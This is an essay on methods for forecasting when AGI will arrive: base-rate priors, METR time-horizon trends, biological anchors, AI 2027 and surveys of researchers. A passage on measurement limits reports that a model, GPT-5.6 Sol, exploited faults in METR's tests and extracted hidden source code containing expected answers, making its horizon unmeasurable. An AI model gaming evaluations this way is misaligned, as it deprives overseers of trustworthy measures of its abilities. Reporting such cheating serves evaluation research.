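Davidson used several reference classes. He imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. He asked what probability she should give to AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is a higher bar than doing most economically valuable work.

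Something that has never been done can still have a real chance of success, as powered flight did before 1903. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating such chances, using the example of how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen N times. The rule adds two imaginary observations, one sunrise and one failure to rise, and takes the share of sunrises in the total, (N + 1) / (N + 2). By 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year, and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

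Davidson thinks this is much too high. The same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If we count months instead of years, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed.

His solution is to start with a lower first-year chance, 1/m. This is like imagining one success and m − 1 failures before the work began. After n real years of failure, there is one success in m + n observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(m + n) and the chance of another failure is (m + n − 1)/(m + n). The chance of failing for k years in a row is the product of k such fractions, with top and bottom both rising by one each year. Almost everything cancels, leaving (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). The chance of success within those k years is whatever remains:

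P(success within k more years) = k / (m + n + k − 1)

The formula gives an even chance of success within the first m − 1 years, which makes m fairly intuitive. Davidson consulted four reference classes to choose its value.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
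| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, but proving one is not much like building AGI. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and combines them by judgement. He prefers a chance of success in the first year between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. After 64 years of failure and with 16 years left, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and his range gives 1.5% to 9%.

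His count stopped in 2020. Counting 70 years of failure, to 2026, and looking ten years ahead, the formula gives 2.6% for m = 300, 5.6% for m = 100 and 7.8% for m = 50. (These three figures are new arithmetic and do not appear in Davidson's study.)

Seventy years of research without success is strong evidence only against the expectation that AGI would come quickly. It reduces an initial annual chance of 1/2 to 1/72, but an initial chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. According to Davidson, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% has to defend the view that, before research began, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

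### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as one attempt, instead of each calendar year. He had based his 1/300 on a field growing at about 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, but the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many attempts as it would at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 attempts, and the next 16 years count as about 40. Putting these into the formula with m = 300 gives 40/498, or 8%, which matches Davidson's figure. The extra future attempts raise the probability by more than the extra past failures lower it.

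He also tried counting each 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system. The price of compute fell by a factor of a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. The most expensive training run in 2020 cost about $4.6 million, and he considered the record rising to $100 million or $100 billion. This method gave about 10%. His central estimate for compute is higher, at 15%, because he also considered how much computation brains and evolution have used. One of those comparisons implies that serious attempts at AGI became possible only recently, so most early failures no longer count.

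These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

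A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from Epoch, called the approach useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI, and so no sensible probability for it. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of identical attempts, but argues that his choice of inputs matters much more than this assumption. When he simulated projects that had to complete several steps in order, the annual chances of success were much lower at first, but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. This is a reasonable defence of the model's shape, but it doesn't help anyone choose m, which still depends on judgement and can change the result tenfold.

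Another reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or to medicine that extends life indefinitely. Davidson uses this worry in his second reference class to argue that the first-year chance can't be very large, because a method that gave every ambitious technology a high chance would predict several revolutions per decade.

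The method's biggest weakness is that the woman in isolation has never seen an AI system, so she doesn't know how close researchers are to AGI. Davidson chose this limitation deliberately. In 2021 he thought it made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Now that models solve research-level mathematics and speed up AI development, it probably makes the estimates too low.

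### What people now mean by "outside view"

Davidson's study is reference class forecasting in the original sense, with stated classes and a calculation that others can check. People often use "outside view" much more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, correcting for one's own bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's compute model is on both this list and his list of things people call the inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

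Kokotajlo's main concern is that people trust all these methods because of evidence that supports only one of them. Several of the methods appear in the dialogue with Erdil and Cotra two years later. Erdil's multiplier for Hofstadter's law is a correction for bias, and his distrust of wild conclusions is close to what Kokotajlo calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. Cotra's remark that big changes are more common over 20 years than over 4 is closest to a base rate, but she gave no list of cases. Each of these may be reasonable, but the Christmas shopping study doesn't support any of them. Kokotajlo wants people to stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and to name the method they are using.

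A later reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that this is no reason to give them up. The reviewer found the distinction extremely helpful and would ask speakers to say more exactly what they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but still preferred his stronger version. Another reader kept both terms because they distinguish arguments based on patterns, such as how often something happens, from arguments about mechanisms. That difference is real, but the reader accepts that it doesn't show which kind of argument is better. For AGI forecasts, it seems worth the few extra words to say "I multiplied by two because projects run late", since other people can then ask where the two came from.

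### When the details should win

Yudkowsky thinks a base rate should settle a question when the new case is like another ball from the same barrel. A student's next essay qualifies because it is as similar to the earlier essays as they are to each other, and the same habits produced them all. The invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI are not similar in this way. When cases differ this much, he argues, people tend to search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, and their opponents respond with a different one. He calls this "reference class tennis".

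Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. People taking a more outside view reason from surface features known to be useful, while a more inside view involves longer chains of inference and more theoretical concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Hanson wanted to know how well earlier predictions using those concepts had turned out. This is a fair demand, because a theory about self-improvement needs its own support even if farming is a poor guide to AI.

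A Bayesian can use both kinds of evidence by taking the base rate as a prior and updating on each detail of the case according to its likelihood ratio. Enthusiasm on Kahneman's textbook team would have had a ratio close to 1, because the teams that gave up had probably been enthusiastic too. A nearly complete manuscript would have been stronger evidence that the team would finish soon, because few teams years from finishing would have had one.

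The same approach shows how far current forecasts are from the base rate. Even Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. After 70 years of failure, and with 14 years left until then, Davidson's formula gives a probability of 7.7% if m = 100 and 3.7% if m = 300. To reach 50%, Erdil needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 12 in the first case and 26 in the second. Anyone who expects AGI much sooner needs far stronger evidence. The comparison is rough because the two milestones aren't identical.

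Ratios of that size are plausible. Four independent observations, each with a ratio of 2, would give a combined ratio of 16, and someone who came out of isolation today would have a lot of evidence to consider. AI researchers' confidence should count for little, since earlier researchers were confident and wrong. Measured progress on hard tasks should count for more, though the cautions about FrontierMath apply to it too.

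## Extending trends and building causal models

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of progress on hard tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The horizons of the best systems have grown for years, and the simplest way to forecast AGI from them is to extend the trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough. Other forecasters build causal models, which calculate progress from its presumed causes, such as compute, money and research effort.

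### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes nearly an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

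Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is 50% when t equals h, and 80% when (t / h)^β equals 1/4. If β is 0.86, this happens when t is a fifth of h, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

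A horizon measures difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

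The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). They trusted this rate more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every system's score and so distorts the rate less.

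In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time. It was still about 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of this speed-up came from changing the tasks, since the old suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

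### From twelve hours to a working month

If the horizon doubles every D months and is H₀ now, then after t months it will be:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t / D)

The time needed to reach some longer horizon H is therefore D × log₂(H / H₀).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to the figures METR (2026) gave that March. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as the milestone to forecast, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, which takes 3.8 doublings.

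The starting point is open to dispute. METR has published some of its tasks, so a model might have seen them in training. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, but without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%. Its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. The table shows how many months after February 2026 each trend would reach 167 hours. (The calculations are new and are not METR's.)

| Doubling time | 50% success, from 12 hours | 50% success, unpublished tasks only, from 7 hours 11 minutes | 80% success, from just over an hour |
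|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 18 months | 29 months |
| 7 months | 27 months | 32 months | 50 months |

The first column gives January 2027, May 2027 and spring 2028, while the slowest entry in the last column gives spring 2030.

So far, the faster trends have predicted better. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, according to an author's note published by METR (2026). Doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by only 2.4. Kwa and colleagues had projected that horizons would reach one month in mid-2029 on the long-run trend, and in 2027 or even late 2026 if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. They had little confidence in the faster projection because it was based on only seven systems.

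Forecasts like these often have misleadingly narrow error bands. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's line to a working year of 2,000 hours and gets its bands by recalculating the trend 10,000 times with different selections of models. These bands leave out any error in METR's tasks, and the paper says its dates hold only if the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and whether the results apply to real work, which their chart leaves out.

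### From a working month to AGI

A system with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would not necessarily be AGI. Richard Ngo proposed the term "1-month AGI" for an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people on any task they are given a month to do. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is narrower, because they tested only software and research tasks. A forecaster who uses the table to date AGI has to assume that the same abilities carry over to most other valuable work, at a success rate high enough to be useful.

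Horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, screen-based work will trail software by about two years. That delay is not very long, so people who trust the trend aren't too worried by uneven abilities.

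A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Most projects that take a human a month involve other people, and often nobody can say exactly what success would look like. METR's newest work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), addresses this by reporting on public models' abilities at AI research. Newsroom America describes some of the harder tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

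*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares METR-style forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Models reached 80% success on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer.

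Part of this gap comes from whose time one counts. When METR tested models on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are based on times like the contractors', while a company's researchers are closer to the maintainers. Dividing 33 by 18 or 5 leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times, which may reflect how messy real work is. At four months per doubling, a constant gap of that size would delay the forecast by less than a year. More worryingly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, extending METR's line would give both the wrong starting point and the wrong growth rate for real work.

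### The tasks are running out

METR has too few hard tasks left to measure the best models properly. None of the tasks in the suite it used for Opus 4.6 takes more than 30 hours. It timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and in May it added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

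Near this ceiling, the curve METR fits is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed at anything shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the highest horizons too, because the longest estimates are disproportionately overestimates.

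Cheating has an even larger effect. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, and scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

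The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, more than the distance from Opus 4.6 to a working month. Depending on the scoring rule, a forecaster could think that the milestone is still more than a year away or that a model has already passed it. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do honestly but may understate what it could do if it stopped cheating. The November update adds longer tasks, which should make the next few measurements more informative.

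### Whether the curve will flatten

Nothing real grows exponentially forever, and sceptics often say that AI progress will follow an S-curve. The usual model is the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. At any horizon H, its proportional growth rate is (1 − H / K) times the original rate.

Suppose the ceiling is one working month. At a horizon of 12 hours, growth would be only 7% slower than at the start, well within the roughly 19% margin of error on METR's original doubling time. The growth rate would not halve until the horizon reached about 84 hours, far beyond what the old suite could measure. The measurements up to February 2026 therefore can't rule out even a ceiling this low.

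METR says it has seen no sign that growth in AI time horizons is slowing. It also says that fitting an S-curve to the early part of that growth is hopeless, because tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. Anyone who predicts that horizons will flatten at a particular level therefore needs a reason for that level other than the curve itself.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can still estimate how long it will last. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that if we have no reason to think a trend is especially near its beginning or end, the chance that it lasts at least another T years after lasting n years is n / (n + T). The trend with a seven-month doubling time has lasted about seven years, so it has a 76% chance of lasting the further 27 months it would need to reach 167 hours. The trend with an 89-day doubling time is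 based on only about two years of data, so it has a 68% chance of lasting another 11 months. Gott's rule is crude and leaves out a lot that people know about AI, but it gives a reasonable default. It also explains why a short, steep trend deserves less trust than a long one, even when the short trend is extended over a shorter period.

Knowing what drives a trend gives better reasons to expect it to continue or stop. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have some real predictive value because they depend on hardware economics and on large investments by people who stand to lose money. Kwa and colleagues think slower compute growth could slow the horizon trend, while training for long tasks and automating AI research could speed it up. In its investigation of Anthropic, METR found no sign of a serious shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that would stop progress within twelve months.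 Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this finding, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study.

The curve could also bend upwards. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Intuitively, each doubling may also take less new skill than the last. Someone who can manage a one-day project may lack the planning skills for a two-day one, but someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one.

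A task's difficulty for AI may not rise steadily with its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They see no prior reason to expect the relationship to stay regular for longer tasks. The trend in time horizons could speed up or slow down just because of how difficulty varies with length, even if the underlying ability of AI systems improved at a constant rate.

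### Biological anchors

Causal models try to avoid relying on a trend line by calculating when the causes of AGI will be sufficient to produce it. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020; TAI stands for transformative AI) was the most influential causal model for several years. It used the compute-based method that she later defended in the dialogue with Erdil and Kokotajlo.

She started from the human brain, which she took to perform something like 10^15 operations per second. A person who reaches the age of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain does about 10^24 operations in growing up. That is one possible estimate of what training requires. Evolution gives a much higher one, since all the nervous systems in the history of animal life may have performed about 10^41 operations. Between these, Cotra estimated the cost of training a neural network roughly as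 capable as a brain. The answer depends on how long the network must work before it finds out whether it did well, because slower feedback makes each lesson more expensive. She gave each of these anchors a weight:

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | Lessons that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
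| Neural network, medium feedback | Lessons that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long feedback | Lessons that last months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' nervous systems | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | 10% |

These estimates assumed the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two or three years. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run to grow to about $100 billion by 2040.

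In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10^17 operations. If the price halved twelve times by 2050, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^20, and $100 billion would buy 4 × 10^31. If better algorithms also halved the computation needed ten times, that would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^34 operations with 2020 methods. Cotra added up the probability that this much computation would be enough, did the same for other years, and got a median of around 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

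Algorithms improved much faster than the model assumed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, ten halvings take less than seven years instead of thirty. They measured performance at predicting text, so the rate may not apply to whatever AGI requires. Still, an error of that size in one input can move the forecast date by decades.

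Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), calling it "the trick that never works". He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power too differently for the comparison to help predict AGI, and he thought the same was true of computation. In his view, AGI will depend on discovering the right methods, and the number of operations needed with the wrong methods is irrelevant. He saw Moravec's 1988 forecast as an earlier failure of the same kind. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, matching a long-standing joke that AI forecasts always put AGI thirty years away.

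Holden Karnofsky replied that he used the anchors to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. If researchers could build AGI by brute force once they had enough computation, a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. The high estimates then indicate how long AGI might take without one, and based on them he thought it was more likely than not to arrive this century.

This is a good reply, but it makes the estimate much less useful. A bound of this kind can persuade someone who thinks AGI is centuries away, but it can't settle a disagreement between 2030 and 2050. It also assumes that brute force would work. The lowest anchor has already failed as a prediction, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the figure for a human lifetime. Yudkowsky was right that the date depended heavily on algorithms, which we can learn little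 about from biology. But he was wrong to dismiss compute as a guide, because AI systems have improved greatly as developers used more of it while mostly keeping the basic methods of 2020.

### From anchors to AI 2027

Cotra assumed that AI itself would not affect how fast algorithms improved or hardware became cheaper. Davidson removed this assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model estimates how much training an AI would need to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, and how much it would need to do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, investors spend more on it and AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which brings the next level closer. He calls the period between 20% and 100% takeoff, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting less than three years and a 25% chance of lasting less than one. Most of the uncertainty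 came from the difference in training between the two levels, which nobody had measured.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors used a similar feedback loop in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a leading AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. They picked 2027 as a plausible year, though Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. One of the two models behind the date of the superhuman coder started from METR's time horizon. It combined estimates of how long a horizon such a coder would need, how many doublings away that was, and how much AI would speed up its own development on the way.

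The forecast depended heavily on whether doublings would get faster. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings then take:

d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, this approaches 10d. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which focused on this curve. A model that uses it is barely affected by where AI is now. Suppose a superhuman coder is ten doublings away. At a constant 4.5 months each, these take 45 months, and on the accelerating curve they take 29. Now suppose today's horizon is a thousand times shorter, which adds ten more doublings. This adds another 45 months on the constant trend, but only 10 on the accelerating one. The result depends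 almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal thought AI 2027 gave little justification for it. When run backwards, the model also matched poorly with horizons that METR had already measured, and a graph the AI 2027 team had shared in public did not come from their model.

Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and corrected the model and its description, but he still defended the accelerating curve for the reasons given above about infinite horizons and longer projects. He and titotal disagreed more fundamentally about whether a model this uncertain is worth having. titotal thought it was too weak to base important decisions on. Lifland argued that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that an explicit model is better than an intuition nobody can inspect.

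The group, by then the AI Futures Project, released a new model at the end of 2025. It simulates the automation of coding, then of research judgement, and then a possible intelligence explosion. Its initial forecast for the automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because AI helps less with research before that point in the new model. The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. According to the METR author's note, changing one parameter, which controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. That 22-year range is almost as large as the gap between Erdil and Cotra in 2023.

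### How AI 2027 has done so far

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's predicted pace. It had earlier judged that the measurable predictions for 2025 came true at about 65% of that pace. The scenario predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 70 to 90%, between mid-2027 and early 2028. This is a strong result for a forecast many people considered absurd in 2025, though the group graded its own forecast.

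Since METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi has agreed with the group that AI research is speeding up ahead of the scenario's schedule. Yet Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. This gap is very large, even though the scenario had warned that horizons on benchmarks and in real work could differ a lot.

Both findings can be true, because they concern different parts of the scenario. AI can speed up research as an assistant, as at Anthropic, without being able to finish a month-long project alone. The scenario seems to have underestimated how much research would speed up by now and overestimated how independently AI would work. If AI in a supporting role can double the speed of progress, long real-world horizons may matter less than the model assumed. But the intelligence explosion in the scenario requires AI that replaces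 researchers, and the speed-up is weaker evidence that such AI is close.

### What a detailed model adds

A model contains only the evidence its builders put into it, so running a simulation thousands of times doesn't add information about AI. A smooth probability distribution can make a few guesses look like a measurement. Agreement between models can also be misleading. METR's trend and the early AI 2027 model both predicted very capable coding systems within a few years, but the model used METR's trend as an input, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

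Still, a model can make the available evidence more useful. Building one forces a forecaster to hold consistent beliefs about compute, spending and algorithms, and can show which of these inputs matter most. Cotra's model and AI 2027 were both most helpful after someone had found what was wrong with them. Without Cotra's model, someone who learned that algorithms were improving four times as fast as expected would have had no clear way to decide how far to move a forecast. AI 2027 published its equations, and titotal could not have found its weak point without them.

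A causal model is also more useful than a trend when conditions change. If governments limited the size of training runs, Davidson's model could be used to estimate the effect, but a line through past horizons could not. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the model has the causes right. Fitting past data is poor evidence of this, since many different models can fit the same few years. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the main assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with events, as scientists do with climate models.

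Until that happens, it seems reasonable to trust these methods more over short periods than long ones. Extending METR's line by one or two doublings requires only that the causes of the trend persist for a few more months. A date for AGI also depends on how strong the feedback will be once AI starts to automate research. Forecasters have almost no data on this and have to rely on judgement.

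## Asking experts and forecasters

Forecasters who don't want to rely on their own judgement can collect other people's. They can survey researchers, run a website where anyone can post a probability, hold a tournament, or put questions to the same panel every month.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that people had made without anyone organising or scoring them. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their latest predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. Many of the 95 dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, but not that they would prove equally accurate. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports the philosopher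 Émile Torres's view that polls of AI experts have a poor track record, but it slightly overstates the evidence when it cites research from 2012, apparently this study, as finding experts no more accurate than the public.

### Scoring and combining forecasts

Tournaments often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone whose real credence is q, but who states p, should expect a score of:

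q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The derivative of the expected score with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

Superforecasters are the top scorers in forecasting tournaments on world politics that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run in the 2010s. Metaculus, a public website, combines its users' forecasts into one, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores users once the answer to a question is known. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025, forecasts of this kind had moved from putting AGI about 50 years away to about five, even on questions that require the AGI to be skilled at robotics.

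Scoring works less well for AGI. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that someone who thinks AGI will bring unimaginable wealth has little reason to care about a prize paid after it arrives. Individual scores also discourage people from sharing what they know. Because forecasting pays badly, most people do it as a hobby and research each question only briefly. Organisers can avoid the long wait for AGI by asking forecasters to predict what another group will say next year, but that rewards them for predicting opinions.

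Averaging many forecasts reduces the errors people make independently, but not the errors they share. With 1,580 people, the independent errors shrink about fortyfold, since the square root of 1,580 is about 40. Sarma and colleagues think the case for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved in that direction. This shift would be more persuasive if survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers didn't all follow the same news.

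### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest results, from answers collected in December 2024. The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, lists the years in which the researchers' combined forecast for HLMI reached 50%.

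| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

To get a date like this, the surveyors ask some researchers when the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask others how likely HLMI is within a given number of years. They fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can differ from the middle researcher's date. If three people give HLMI by 2040 a 5%, 30% and 90% chance, the average is about 42%, but the middle answer is 30%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), published by AI Impacts, examines such choices. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years even with the same definition.

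The wording of the milestone can shift forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later.

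Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the surveyors asked when occupations would become automatable, and told researchers to think about feasibility, not adoption. A more likely cause is that the surveyors first asked about particular jobs, including the one each researcher expected to be automated last, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. In the 2024 survey, the date for occupations was 2098, still 56 years after the date for HLMI. Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large.

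The headline dates come only from the question about tasks. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that leaving out the occupations question biased its result. A planner could cite the same survey to support either 2042 or 2098. A gap this large suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast before being asked, so it is hard to put much weight on either date.

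The movement between surveys may be more informative. A coherent forecaster cannot expect to revise her credence in a particular direction, because her present credence in a hypothesis H is already an average of the credences she might have after seeing whether E occurs:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A forecaster who expects to become more confident in a prediction should be more confident in it now. Years that pass without high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should, if anything, push its median forecast date later. Instead, the median date in surveys of researchers has moved earlier three times, by 19 years in total. This suggests that researchers had underestimated progress, though three revisions are few and each survey had different respondents.

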